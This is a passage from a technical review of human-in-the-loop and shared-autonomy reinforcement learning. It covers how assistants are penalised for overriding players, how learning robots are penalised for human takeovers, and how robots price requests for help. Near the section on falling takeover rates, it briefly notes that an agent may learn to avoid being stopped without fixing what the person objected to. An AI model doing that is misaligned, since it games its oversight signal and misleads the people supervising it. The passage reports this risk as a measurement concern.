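where α sets the size of the adjustment.

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $c' = 0.2$, λ rises by $0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$ after an override and falls by $0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$ after any other step. Two overrides in ten steps add 0.16 and the other eight steps remove 0.16, so λ stays level on average when the assistant overrides 20% of the time. At a rate of 40%, λ rises by an average of 0.02 per step until the penalty makes overriding less attractive. If the assistant would override less than 20% of the time even without a penalty, λ should fall to 0 and stay there.

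The algorithm has to enforce that lower limit, because the update formula alone could make λ negative. The assistant would then earn extra reward for overriding a player who needed no help.

### What happened with simulated players

The researchers tested the three schemes in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags, and in the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* All the players were programs. In Lunar Lander, one did nothing, one repeated its previous action 80% of the time, one acted at random 25% of the time, and one only fired a side engine to move towards the landing pad. The Mario player was a skilled program that sometimes took a random action. For each setting, the researchers trained ten assistants and tested each in 100 games. They compared the results with those of a 2018 method by Reddy, Dragan and Levine, which overrides the player when the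 estimated value of the player's action falls too far below that of the best action.

The fixed penalty gave the best trade-off in almost every comparison. In Mario, it achieved a nearly optimal score while overriding the player on 21% of steps. But to find good settings, the researchers had to try 13 penalties between 0 and 50 in Lunar Lander and eight between 0 and 5 in Mario. In Lunar Lander, an assistant with $\lambda = 2$ overrode the player more often when the craft was falling fast or tilting steeply, and so was likely to crash.

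The budget kept overrides within the limit but usually earned less reward than the fixed penalty at the same override rate. It did especially badly with the player that repeated its actions, because that player's games lasted much longer. A budget of 50 overrides covers a quarter of a 200-step game but only a twentieth of a 1,000-step game. A budget chosen for typical games therefore gives the slowest players the least help per minute, and they may need it most.

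With the self-adjusting penalty, the assistants scored high but tended to override often, even with target rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The researchers describe the target as a way for users to limit how often they lose control, for example to 10% of the time, but the penalty did not reliably enforce that limit. They explain that the assistant still overrides whenever the benefit exceeds the penalty. That should be temporary, since λ keeps rising while the override rate is above the target. Presumably λ had not risen far enough by the end of training.

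No people played in these comparisons, so they show the trade-off between overrides and game score but not how players feel about being overridden. The researchers use the number of overrides as a proxy for the player's experience. This is plausible for someone who wants to play unaided, but people's reactions to a different assistant suggest it is not always right.

### The smallest correction for a required score

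Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, reversed the problem. Instead of limiting overrides and maximising reward, they set a required return $d$ and minimised the assistant's corrections. Their assistant adds a correction $a_r$ to the player's action, and the game executes the sum. It solves

$$\min_{\pi_r}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert a_r \rVert\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi_r) > d,$$

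where $\lVert a_r \rVert$ is the size of the correction and $J$ is the expected return. A small nudge therefore costs less than a full reversal, whereas a count of overrides treats them alike.

With a multiplier μ on the shortfall in return, the assistant minimises $\mathbb{E}[\lVert a_r \rVert] + \mu(d - J)$. Dividing by μ, this is equivalent to maximising $J - \tfrac{1}{\mu}\mathbb{E}[\lVert a_r \rVert]$, so the help penalty is $1/\mu$. If the return is below $d$, μ rises, the help penalty falls and the assistant corrects more. The approach suits a designer who knows what level of safety the system needs. It is harder to use when nobody knows what return is achievable, because a requirement set too high makes the assistant take over almost completely.

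The return in this design covers only things that matter for any goal, such as not crashing. Because the assistant does not know where the player wants to go, it can serve several tasks, but it can also meet its requirement while making the player's task harder. Schaff and Walter trained three assistants, each with a different simulated player, and tested them in Lunar Lander and in a task where the player flies a drone to a target. The results for the player that repeats its actions 80% of the time show both the benefit and the drawback.

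| Assistant trained with | Lunar Lander: success | Lunar Lander: crashes | Drone: success | Drone: crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 38.9% | 56.7% | 67.6% | 23.4% |
| Player that repeats actions | 55.2% | 39.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Player that acts at random half the time | 82.8% | 7.3% | 70.0% | 20.2% |
| Players that imitate human beginners | 62.4% | 29.3% | 68.6% | 20.0% |

The drone assistant trained with the repetitive player almost eliminated crashes, but it held the drone so steady that the player hardly ever reached the target. The assistant trained on random actions was the most helpful in both tasks, even though the test player did not act at random. Schaff and Walter suggest that random actions exposed it to a wider range of situations. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026), which applies the same kind of assistant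 to delicate manipulation with a real robot, still treats the choice of simulated operator as a central design problem.

Schaff and Walter also tested their assistants with people, using the versions trained on imitations of beginners. Sixteen participants played Lunar Lander with and without help, and did not know which assistant was active. They landed successfully in 90% of games with the assistant, and every participant did significantly better with it than without it. They also rated it as more responsive and more trustworthy than a placebo that never changed their actions, although the placebo would have ranked first if the assistants were judged only by how rarely they overrode people.

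The benefits were smaller in the drone task, which had another group of 16 participants. Success rates rose significantly for seven of them, and crash rates fell significantly for eleven. The assistant often overrode participants' commands in order to stabilise the drone, and more attempts ran out of time. On average, participants still preferred the assistant to the placebo. Both groups were small and mostly male, and the tasks were hard for beginners, who have more reason to welcome help than experienced operators.

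### Penalties for changing who is in control

A penalty on every override charges for the time the assistant spends in control. Fifty overrides in a row cost 50λ, and so do fifty overrides that alternate with the player's own actions, although the second pattern would be much harder to play with. Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, separate the two burdens. Their total cost is

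$$\sum_t \big[\,E_t + K(d_t) + X(d_{t-1} \to d_t)\,\big],$$

where $E_t$ is the cost of what happens in the task at step $t$, $d_t$ is whoever is in control at that step, $K$ is the cost of having them in control, and $X$ is the cost of a change. The reason for the last term is that each handover puts an extra mental load on the person. The state has to include who was in control at the previous step, since otherwise the system could not tell whether a choice involved a change.

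Suppose the penalty is 1 for each minute of human control and 5 for each switch between human and machine. Twenty minutes of human control in one block, with the machine in control before and after, gives a total penalty of $20 + 2 \times 5 = 30$. The same twenty minutes in five separate blocks gives $20 + 10 \times 5 = 70$. A system with these penalties will not switch control in response to small changes in the situation. It may also keep a person driving on an easy stretch of road because another difficult stretch is close.

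In *Flip-Team*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) derived exact thresholds for this behaviour when a person can take over from a machine. Let $h$ be the cost of a takeover to the person, $a$ the machine's cost of taking part in a handover, and $p$ the probability that an attempted takeover succeeds. If the machine has not asked to be relieved, the person should take over when human control would reduce future costs by at least $h/p$. The person should hand control back only when machine control would reduce future costs by at least $h + a$. With $h = 2$, $a = 1$ and $p = 0.8$, the thresholds are 2.5 and 3. If neither threshold is met, control should stay where it is. An unreliable takeover button raises the takeover threshold in the same way as a helper who often fails to answer. They tested the thresholds only in simulations with known costs, which don't show whether people switch near these thresholds.

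*Optimizing Risk-averse Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2024) uses a penalty that levels off as interventions accumulate. A software manager decides which team member should act, and it has to reconsider whenever the team comes too close to danger. Its reward at the end of an episode is $1 - \tanh(\nu\rho)$ if the team reaches the goal and $-\tanh(\nu\rho)$ if not, where ρ is the number of times the manager had to step in and ν sets the strength of the penalty. Because tanh stays below 1, a success always scores more than a failure, however many interventions it took. However, late interventions barely reduce the reward. At $\nu = 0.1$, the first ten interventions reduce it by 0.76, the next ten by 0.20 and the ten after that by 0.03. If each of these decisions interrupted a person, the penalty for each further interruption would shrink as that person grew more tired.

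### Reward scale

Only the ratio between penalty and reward matters. Multiplying the grid world's rewards by ten and leaving the penalty at 3 has the same effect as cutting the penalty to 0.3, so the assistant overrides the player in more cells. A penalty that works in one game is therefore a poor guide to the right penalty for another, and even a small change to the task reward can require a new search.

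Budgets and target rates avoid part of this problem because they are counted in overrides. The self-adjusting scheme still depends on the scale of the rewards through α. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a target of 20%, λ rises by 0.08 per override, so it needs at least 625 overrides to get from 0 to 50. In a game with large rewards, λ may still be far too low when training ends. A larger α speeds this up but makes λ swing more widely around its final level. Schaff and Walter's required return is instead stated in units of reward, so the designer must change it whenever the reward changes.

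### Discounting

Discounting shrinks later penalties as well as later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, two overrides ten steps from now carry a smaller total penalty than one today, so the assistant has an incentive to delay a correction even if waiting doubles the number of corrections. Discounting can also have the opposite effect, because the benefit of an early correction may arrive much later and shrink too.

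A limit on the discounted number of overrides can fail to prevent constant overriding late in a long task. Suppose the limit is 5 and the discount factor is 0.99. If an assistant never overrides the player in the first 300 steps of a 1,000-step game and then overrides every action, it overrides the player 700 times, but its discounted total is about 4.9, which is within the limit.

*On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* leaves discounting out of its constrained problem on the grounds that discounting would allow more interventions as an episode grew longer. Its list of training settings nevertheless gives discount factors of 0.99 for Lunar Lander and 0.9 for Mario, so the assistants it tested were probably trained with discounting. A designer can avoid these extra interventions by discounting only the task reward and keeping a separate, undiscounted count of overrides, or by including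 the remaining budget in the state.

### Trade-offs that no fixed penalty can reach

Some policies are not optimal at any value of λ, even when they are what the user wants. Suppose an assistant can follow one of three policies. Policy A never overrides the player and succeeds 50% of the time. Policy B makes four overrides per game and succeeds 60% of the time, and policy C makes ten and succeeds 90% of the time. If success is worth 1, their expected scores are as follows.

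| Policy | Score at λ = 0.03 | Score at λ = 0.04 | Score at λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no overrides | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B: four overrides | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| C: ten overrides | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Policy C is best when the penalty is below 0.04, A is best when it is above, and B is never best. If a designer raises the penalty gradually, the number of overrides drops directly from ten to zero.

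If the user wants an average of at most four overrides per game, the best solution is to use C in a random 40% of games and A in the rest. This averages four overrides and succeeds in 66% of games, which is better than B. If the user wants at most four overrides in every game, the random mixture breaks this limit, because 40% of games would have ten. B is then the best of the three, and a budget of four can produce it.

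*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where no fixed weights lead to the right behaviour. An agent moves between a central area and two outer regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each outer region and as much of the rest as possible in the centre. The best policy is to choose at random between the two available moves at every step, which gives each place a third of the time. Suppose the agent instead earns 1 for each step in the centre and a fixed weight for each step in an outer region. If both weights are below 1, it spends half its time in the centre, the most the layout allows. If either weight is above 1, it stays permanently in the outer region with the larger weight. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same reward, so the agent has no reason to choose the best one.

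Adjusting the weights automatically does not make the policy settle. In the example with policies A, B and C, λ would hover around 0.04, and the assistant would alternate between stretches of C and A. The long-run average can meet the target even though neither policy does by itself. Stopping the training and keeping the latest policy then gives either ten overrides per game or none. This may have contributed to the poor control of override rates in the Lunar Lander and Mario tests, but it can't be checked from the results.

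Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the problem by adding λ to the state. They train one policy for every value of λ and keep updating λ while the agent is in use. A run of overrides then raises λ and makes the agent hold back, so λ records how far the agent has departed from its target. They prove that the long-run average meets the constraint and that the reward comes close to the best possible. Another solution is to save the policies from different stages of training and choose among them at random, but storing thousands of neural networks is seldom practical.

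Continuing to train the policy during use would also work in principle, but the policy would adapt slowly. In their simulation of the three-place task, the weight for one region passed 1 after about 382,000 rounds of training, and the agent's behaviour changed only after about 390,000. When the state included λ, the behaviour changed immediately. But the guarantee covers only the long-run average. A person who uses the assistant for ten minutes might see constant overrides or none, so a limit for each session still requires a budget.

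## Penalising a learning agent when a person takes over

The assistants described so far decide when to override a person. But when a robot or vehicle learns by trial and error, a person often watches it and takes over when it goes wrong. Operators in the *Res-HIL* experiments take over when the robot arm's motion is likely to cause failure, damage or a departure from the task that the arm cannot correct. They return control once the arm can recover by itself. The training algorithm assigns a negative reward to each takeover.

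Without that penalty, a robot can learn the wrong thing from a takeover. Suppose an arm pushes a plug against the edge of a socket, the person lifts it clear, and the arm then completes the insertion and earns a reward of 10. The stored record shows a plug against the edge, followed shortly by success. Most of these learning algorithms use a critic, a neural network that estimates the future reward of an action in a given state. From records like this one, the critic may learn that pushing against the edge is harmless. In *GAINS*, a study of learning from inconsistent takeovers, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observed that real robots often return to undesired states even after repeated corrections. They attribute this to critics that overvalue those states, partly because the person acts differently there than the robot would.

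### Learning without a hand-written reward

Takeovers can also replace the task reward. A reward function for driving has to balance speed, comfort and safety, including in situations its designer never considered. In *HAIM-DRL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) cite a 2023 survey in which 92% of expert practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said their own reward was suboptimal. Instead of designing a task reward, Huang and colleagues treat a takeover as a sign that the person disapproves of the car's behaviour, and the absence of a takeover as approval.

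Huang and colleagues do without a task reward, as *RLIF* does, but they adjust the critic directly. Whenever the expert takes over in state $s$, training reduces the difference

$$\hat Q(s, a_{\text{agent}}) - \hat Q(s, a_{\text{human}}),$$

where $\hat Q$ is the critic's estimate. This lowers the estimate for the action the expert rejected and raises it for the action the expert chose. Further updates carry these values back to earlier states, so the car learns to prefer actions that lead to situations the expert would steer towards.

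The full objective also subtracts expected penalties for future takeovers and for disturbing the traffic behind. Huang and colleagues calculate the disturbance from a standard model of how drivers follow the car in front. The disturbance term is in effect a hand-written reward, presumably needed because an expert watching the road ahead would rarely take over to spare the drivers behind.

These methods depend heavily on how well the person intervenes. *HAIM-DRL* assumes that the expert rarely acts unsafely after taking over and rarely fails to stop an unsafe action by the car. It uses these two assumptions to derive an upper limit on the risk of failure during training. The assumptions allow unnecessary takeovers, which don't make training less safe but do make learning worse, because each one marks an acceptable action as bad.

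If takeover penalties are the only rewards, the person must also take over when the agent makes no progress. Otherwise, a car that never leaves its parking space gets a total of 0, the highest possible. *Res-HIL* and Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by adding the takeover penalty to a reward for finishing the task.

### Three forms of the penalty

The simplest form is a fixed penalty at the start of each takeover. Let $I_t$ be 1 when the person is in control at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The driving algorithm PHIL, from *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, changes the reward $r_t$ to

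$$\tilde r_t = r_t - \begin{cases} \lambda & \text{if } I_t = 1 \text{ and } I_{t-1} = 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

It sets λ to 10, so a takeover costs as much as a collision and cancels the reward for reaching the goal.

This formula puts the penalty on the first step the person controls. The stored record of that step contains the person's action, so the critic learns a low value for that action and may rate the agent's rejected action more highly. PHIL counteracts this by also training the agent to copy the person's actions. *RLIF* and *GAINS* put the penalty one step earlier, on the last action the agent chose itself. In *GAINS* the penalty is 1 and the reward for success is 10.

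Another form makes the penalty depend on how far the agent and the person disagree. HACO, a 2022 method by Li, Peng and Zhou for training simulated cars, uses the cost

$$C = 1 - \frac{a_{\text{agent}} \cdot a_{\text{human}}}{\lVert a_{\text{agent}}\rVert\,\lVert a_{\text{human}}\rVert}$$

at the first step of a takeover, and *HAIM-DRL* adopted it. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two actions, treated as arrows. The cost is 0 if the arrows point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. If the person reacts late and the car has already begun to correct itself, the two actions agree and the car receives little or no penalty. HACO's developers reported that a fixed cost of 1 per takeover worked less well.

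However, cosine similarity ignores the size of the actions. Suppose a car brakes at a tenth of full strength, and the person takes over to brake fully. Both actions point in the same direction, so the cost is 0, even though the person took over because the car braked too weakly. If the car instead accelerates very slightly while the person brakes very slightly, the cost is 2, the maximum.

*Res-HIL*, which penalises the steps before a takeover, makes the penalty smaller for earlier steps. If $t$ is the last step before the person takes control, the rewards become

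$$\tilde r_{t-i} = r_{t-i} - \lambda\rho^i, \qquad i = 0, \dots, N-1,$$

where $N$ is the number of steps that receive a penalty and ρ sets how quickly it shrinks for earlier steps. The experiments used $\lambda = 0.05$, $\rho = 0.6$ and $N = 3$, which gives penalties of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018. The penalty shrinks because an earlier action is less certain to have caused the takeover.

Only the first two takeovers in an episode are penalised. Each carries a total penalty of 0.098, so the penalties add up to at most 0.196, about 2% of the reward of 10 for success. *GAINS* has no such limit on the total penalty. In its longest simulated task, the person may take over up to 15 times per episode, and eleven takeovers are enough for the penalties to exceed the reward for success, ignoring discounting.

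### Which steps get the blame

Suppose a robot arm takes 12 steps to plug in a connector. It approaches correctly in steps 1 to 3, turns the wrong way in step 4 and continues in that direction until step 6. A person then takes over for three steps and moves the arm at right angles to the direction it was trying to go. The arm finishes the task alone. The table shows how each method would change the reward, excluding the reward for success.

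| Step | What happens | PHIL | GAINS | HACO | Res-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Correct approach | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Wrong turn | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.018 |
| 5 | Continues the wrong way | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.03 |
| 6 | Continues the wrong way | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 7 | Person takes over | −10 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 8–9 | Person in control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10–12 | Arm finishes the task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

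Only Res-HIL directly penalises the wrong turn in step 4, and it gives that step the smallest of its three penalties. If the person had reacted one step later, Res-HIL would have penalised steps 5 to 7 and missed the original mistake.

The other methods penalise step 4 indirectly, because the return from any step includes later penalties. With a discount factor of 0.97, the penalty in the GAINS column lowers the return from step 4 by 0.94 and the return from step 1 by 0.86. Within a single episode, the penalty therefore counts against the correct approach almost as much as against the wrong turn. The critic can learn to distinguish the two only from many episodes, including some in which the arm turned the right way and nobody took over.

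This comparison takes time, especially on a real robot. The critic updates its estimate for each step from its estimate for the next, so the penalty for a takeover only gradually affects the estimates for earlier steps. Penalising earlier steps directly is faster, but the designer has to guess how long the person took to react.

### How much the penalty helps

*Res-HIL* tested its method on a real robot arm. The arm started with a policy trained to imitate 20 demonstrations and learned corrections to that policy's actions. The five tasks were an easy and a hard version of putting a peg into a hole, fitting a vent lid, and two versions of routing a cable around an obstacle and plugging it in. Training took up to 20 minutes on the easy peg task and 45 minutes on each of the others. The researchers repeated each training run three times and tested the policies from 50 preset starting positions.

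| Method | Easy peg | Hard peg | Vent lid | Cable, two cameras | Cable, three cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of 20 demonstrations | 36% | 28% | 44% | 46% | 70% |
| Imitation of 100 demonstrations | 84% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 92% |
| HIL-SERL | 100% | 94% | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| Res-HIL | 100% | 96% | 100% | 88% | 100% |

HIL-SERL (2025) also learns from human corrections, but it trains the whole policy and does not penalise takeovers. Because the two methods differ in several ways, the table cannot show how much the penalty contributed.

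The researchers tested the penalty separately on the easy peg task. The full method reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the penalty, the arm reached 92% after 30 minutes, its performance had still not settled, and operators had to keep taking over throughout training. When the researchers kept the penalty but did not train the arm to copy the operators' corrections, success fell to 20%. On this task, learning from the corrections contributed more to success than the penalty did.

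The penalty had a surprisingly large effect for its size. With the study's discount factor of 0.97, finishing one step later reduces a success reward of 10 by 0.3, three times the total penalty for a takeover. This may be because the arm rarely succeeds early in training, so takeovers provide most of the information about which actions are bad. If so, the penalty may help less in a task with frequent rewards, but a test on one easy task cannot settle this.

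The driving experiments are less informative about the penalty. PHIL learned to turn left across traffic and to steer through highway congestion in a simulator, using a program trained to imitate a person's corrections. In the left-turn task, it matched the other methods' best average reward in fewer than 50 episodes. But two of the three other methods that used human guidance also penalised takeovers, so the penalty does not explain PHIL's advantage over those two. The researchers tested PHIL's components separately and found each useful. They attributed its final performance mainly to how it reuses stored corrections, favouring those that the critic rates well above the agent's own action.

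### Late, early and inconsistent takeovers

All these penalties are based on the assumption that the moment of a takeover shows when the agent went wrong. To test how consistent people are, Zhang and colleagues collected 100 videos of robots failing at 52 manipulation tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would take over. More than half of their choices differed by over 10 frames, or a third of a second. For the less consistent operator, 39% differed by 20 to 50 frames and 13% by more than 100 frames, or over 3.3 seconds.

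The operators were watching recordings, not controlling a robot, so their timing might differ during real training. They may have been more consistent than in real training because repeated viewing let them know what was coming, or less consistent because nothing depended on their reaction. Two people are also too few to show how much operators vary. Still, the same person sometimes reacted to the same failure at very different moments.

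These delays are long compared with the three steps that *Res-HIL* penalises. Its arm acts seven times a second, so those steps cover about 0.43 seconds. If the person reacts one second after the mistake, all three penalties fall on later actions. A longer window would include the mistake more often but would also penalise more correct actions when the person reacts quickly. Choosing the window better would require a model of how the particular operator decides when to step in.

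Some methods look for the mistake instead of assuming a fixed delay. According to *Res-HIL*, PACT (2026) learns from demonstrations how a task should progress and uses this to find the part of the episode that went wrong before a takeover. This should cope better with varying reaction times, provided the progress model detects the mistake. A more cautious method, from Liu and colleagues' *Robot Learning on the Job*, marks a fixed number of steps before each takeover as poor and stops the robot from imitating them. If the takeover is badly timed, the robot loses some good training data, but the good actions don't receive a negative reward.

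*GAINS* still penalises only the last step before a takeover, but its critic estimates the whole range of possible returns for each action, not just the average as an ordinary critic does. During training, the robot compares the less favourable outcomes of several candidate actions and chooses the action for which those outcomes are best.

Suppose one action returns 10 in 60% of cases and −1 in the rest, while another always returns 5. An ordinary critic rates the first higher because it averages 5.6. *GAINS* averages only roughly the worst 70% of outcomes, which gives about 3.7 for the first action, so the robot chooses the second. If people take over unpredictably after an action, its returns vary more and the robot tends to avoid it.

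This approach makes the robot cautious where outcomes vary, but the critic cannot separate variation caused by the person from variation caused by a risky action. It also does not correct for a person who always takes over late by the same amount, because a constant delay adds no variation and the penalty still falls on the wrong action every time.

In simulation, people decided when to take over, and specially trained programs supplied the corrections. The full method reached 94% success on a task of arranging three boxes, which the researchers report is 44% better than *RLIF*. Removing the cautious choice of actions lowered success by 13.4% and added an average of 28 safety violations during training. On two easier tasks, a method that largely imitated the corrections did about as well, probably because they were reliable.

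The method also worked on real robots, reaching over 90% success at picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug within 35 to 60 minutes. *RLIF* did poorly on the USB task, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to late or inaccurate takeovers when the operator could not see the plug clearly. That is plausible, but they did not compare consistent and inconsistent operators on the same task. The new critic also avoids overestimating returns in general, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from handling inconsistent takeovers.

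PHIL's robustness test leaves the same question open. The researchers replaced a third of the simulated person's corrections with random actions and found little change in how far the trained car drove before failing. However, they kept the conditions for a takeover the same, so they did not test poorly timed takeovers.

Unnecessary takeovers can make the agent abandon a good strategy, particularly when the penalty is large. Suppose a direct approach always succeeds but makes the operator so nervous that they take over half the time, while a roundabout approach succeeds in 80% of attempts and never prompts a takeover. If success is worth 10 and failure carries no penalty, the roundabout approach earns 8 on average. The direct approach earns 5 with a takeover penalty of 10, 9.5 with a penalty of 1, and about 9.95 with the penalties used in *Res-HIL*, so only the largest penalty favours the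 roundabout approach. A designer who expects nervous operators should keep the penalty small relative to the reward for success.

### Why fewer takeovers need not mean a better agent

Researchers often report a falling takeover rate as a sign of progress. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also includes takeovers in its objective, which subtracts a penalty from the task reward for each step with human intervention. But the paper gives no value for this penalty and describes a training procedure that does not apply it. The system instead reduces takeovers by having a second learned module intervene before a person does.

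The module estimates how close the robot is to finishing the task. If progress over the last eight steps is too slow, it searches a memory of earlier episodes for a similar situation that later improved, then steers the robot towards the improved state. The person can still take over if this fails. In five real tasks with a robot arm, the module reduced the share of training steps under human control from 34.3% with HIL-SERL to 14.6%. Average success over 20 test episodes per task rose from 81% to 88%.

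The benefit to the robot's own policy was less clear in a later paper, *UniIntervene++* (October 2026), which tested both methods on a partly different set of five tasks. *UniIntervene* again needed much less human control than HIL-SERL (18.8% of steps against 54.0%), but both averaged 83.7% success. AutoSERL, which guides the robot with a single recorded demonstration, needed the least human control of the three, at 14.3% of steps, but also had the lowest success rate, at 73.7%.

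*UniIntervene++* reduced human control much further, to 0.77% of steps, and raised average success to 89.7%. Yet a person or an automated helper was in control for 56% of training steps. One automated helper steers the arm back towards a recorded demonstration, and the other carries out a plan built from programmed movements. The reward for the agent that allocates control includes a penalty for each call to a helper and another for running any controller for a long time.

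On a ring-moving task, people controlled only 0.3% of training steps, even though the robot's own policy started with a success rate of zero and ended at 88%. The low takeover rate was therefore almost useless for measuring this improvement. The policy's share of control was a better measure, rising from 36% to 91% as its success rate increased.

Takeovers can also decline because the agent becomes timid. When *GAINS* removed a change to the training loss that strengthens learning from rare successes, the robot committed fewer safety violations, but success on the box task fell by 30.7% because the robot made too little progress. An operator who takes over only for dangerous actions would see this robot as an improvement. Hesitation can also lower the reported takeover rate without reducing people's work, because many studies measure the share of steps under human control. Twenty steps of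 human control are 20% of a 100-step episode but 10% of a 200-step one.

An operator who grows tired or more trusting may take over less often even if the agent behaves as before. The agent may also learn to avoid being stopped without fixing the behaviour the person objected to.

Testing the agent without help avoids most of these problems. *Res-HIL* tests its policy at fixed intervals during training, always from the same starting positions. In their real-robot experiments, Zhang and colleagues count any episode with a takeover as a failure, so the operator's help cannot raise the success rate, although an overcautious operator can lower it.

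*UniIntervene++* adds a similar check to training by regularly giving the learning policy a period without automated help. The robot passes if it makes enough progress along a demonstrated path without straying too far from it. After several passes in a row, the unassisted periods become longer.

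## Robots that request help

A worker beside a robot arm could help by packing an object, teaching the robot how to grip it, or just telling the robot which bin it belongs in. Packing takes effort every time, while teaching takes more effort once and may save work later. A single help penalty would weigh all three requests equally.

### Separate prices for separate kinds of help

Vats, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning*, gave each kind of request its own price. Their planner, COIL, starts with a list of tasks, such as 20 objects due to arrive on a conveyor. For each task, the robot can use a skill it already has, hand the task over, ask for a lesson, or ask how the person wants the task done. COIL looks for the plan that maximises

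$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big( r^i_{\text{task}} - c^i_{\text{hum}} - c^i_{\text{skill}} - c^i_{\text{pref}} - c^i_{\text{rob}} \big).$$

The cost of human effort is $c_{\text{hum}}$ when the robot asks the human to do the task, $c_{\text{skill}}$ when it asks the human to teach it, and $c_{\text{pref}}$ when it asks for a preference. The robot's own work costs $c_{\text{rob}}$. The task reward $r_{\text{task}}$ is at most 0, and in the experiments it fell by 100 if the robot failed to carry out a skill or put an object in the wrong place.

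In most of the experiments, handing a task to the person cost 80, asking for a preference cost 20 and a robot attempt cost 10. Vats and colleagues set the cost of a lesson, $c_{\text{skill}}$, at 50, 100 or 200 to represent teachers with different amounts of experience. If one lesson and one preference request are enough for all $m$ objects of the same type, the total cost is $c_{\text{skill}} + 20 + 10m$, compared with $80m$ if the person handles them all.

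| Times the object appears | Person handles all | Lesson costs 50 | Lesson costs 100 | Lesson costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 130 | 230 |
| 2 | 160 | 90 | 140 | 240 |
| 3 | 240 | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| 4 | 320 | 110 | 160 | 260 |

When the penalty for a lesson is 100, the robot should ask for one if the object will appear at least twice. When the penalty is 200, it should ask only if the object will appear at least four times.

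The calculation becomes harder when skills carry over between similar objects, because each possible lesson then covers a different set of tasks. Vats and colleagues treat this as a facility location problem, the kind a company faces when it decides which warehouses to open and which shops each one should supply. If the planner opens the set of facilities $O$, the total cost is

$$C(O) = \sum_{k \in O} a_k + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{k \in O} s_{ki},$$

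where $a_k$ is the cost of opening facility $k$ and $s_{ki}$ is the cost of serving task $i$ from it. The planner looks for the set with the lowest total. A lesson is a facility with an opening cost of $c_{\text{skill}}$ that can serve the current task and similar later ones. Handing over a task is a facility that can serve only that task. A skill the robot already has costs nothing to open. Fast approximate methods exist for this problem, and in the researchers' tests they found nearly the cheapest plan much sooner than an exact solver did.

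COIL asks about a preference only if the answer should lower the cost of the whole plan by at least the cost of the question. Suppose an object appears three times, a lesson costs 100, and the robot has no idea which of three places the person wants it in. Guessing would add an expected penalty of about 67 per object, so the best plan without a question is to hand over all three objects, at a total cost of 240. Asking lowers the total to 150. If the object appears only once, the person should handle it whether or not the robot asks, so the question would add 20 to the cost with no benefit.

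Vats and colleagues compared COIL with C-ADL, an extension of the 2022 scheduling planner for human-robot teams. C-ADL asks about a preference whenever the robot is less than 80% confident of it, even if the person will end up doing the task. The last column of the table is the number of objects multiplied by the penalty for handing one over, which was 50 for the conveyor.

| Test | Price of a lesson | COIL | C-ADL | Person handles everything |
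|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, 15 objects | 50 | 631 | 631 | 1,200 |
| Grid world, 15 objects | 100 | 840 | 893 | 1,200 |
| Grid world, 15 objects | 200 | 1,158 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Simulated arm, 30 objects | 50 | 1,519 | 1,705 | 2,400 |
| Simulated arm, 30 objects | 100 | 1,722 | 1,990 | 2,400 |
| Simulated arm, 30 objects | 200 | 2,099 | 2,644 | 2,400 |
| Real conveyor, 20 objects | 100 | 870 | 1,075 | 1,000 |

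In the grid world with the cost of a lesson set at 100, almost all of the saving came from asking 2.7 fewer questions on average. In the conveyor task, C-ADL's plan cost more than having the person pack every object, mainly because C-ADL asked 14 preference questions, compared with 1.5 for COIL.

The larger savings with the simulated arm came partly from adapting to failed lessons. One of the objects was a mug too wide for the gripper. After a failed lesson, COIL lowered its estimate of the chance that another would work and assigned the remaining mugs to the person. Without this adjustment, the plans cost 1,630, 1,940 and 2,495 at the three lesson prices. The conveyor figures exclude a fifth run, in which the robot could not learn to handle a shiny white mug. COIL stopped requesting lessons after the first and assigned 19 of the 20 objects to the person, but the run still cost 1,280, more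 than if the person had packed everything from the start.

The researchers chose the weights in these totals themselves instead of basing them on effort that people reported, and on the conveyor a trained program supplied the demonstrations. The results show that COIL plans well if the weights are right. COIL must also know in advance which objects will arrive. A factory might know this from its orders, but a household robot usually would not.

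### Whether the person will help

COIL's penalties for asking for help don't depend on whom the robot asks or what that person is doing, and it plans as if that person will agree. A robot delivering mail in an office has to ask people who have their own work and no duty to help it. In *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021) estimated how likely such people are to agree.

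Researchers built an online game in which each player maintained computers in an office and lost points for starting a job late. A mail robot sometimes asked the player to lead it to a room. The researchers varied how much time the player had and how often the robot asked. The 140 players received 1,260 requests in total. They gave accurate help on 29% of them, clicked "Can't Help" on 21%, and ignored 45%.

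The fitted model gives the probability of help as

$$P(\text{help}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f}}, \qquad f = h + c_1 + c_2 b + c_3 b \rho.$$

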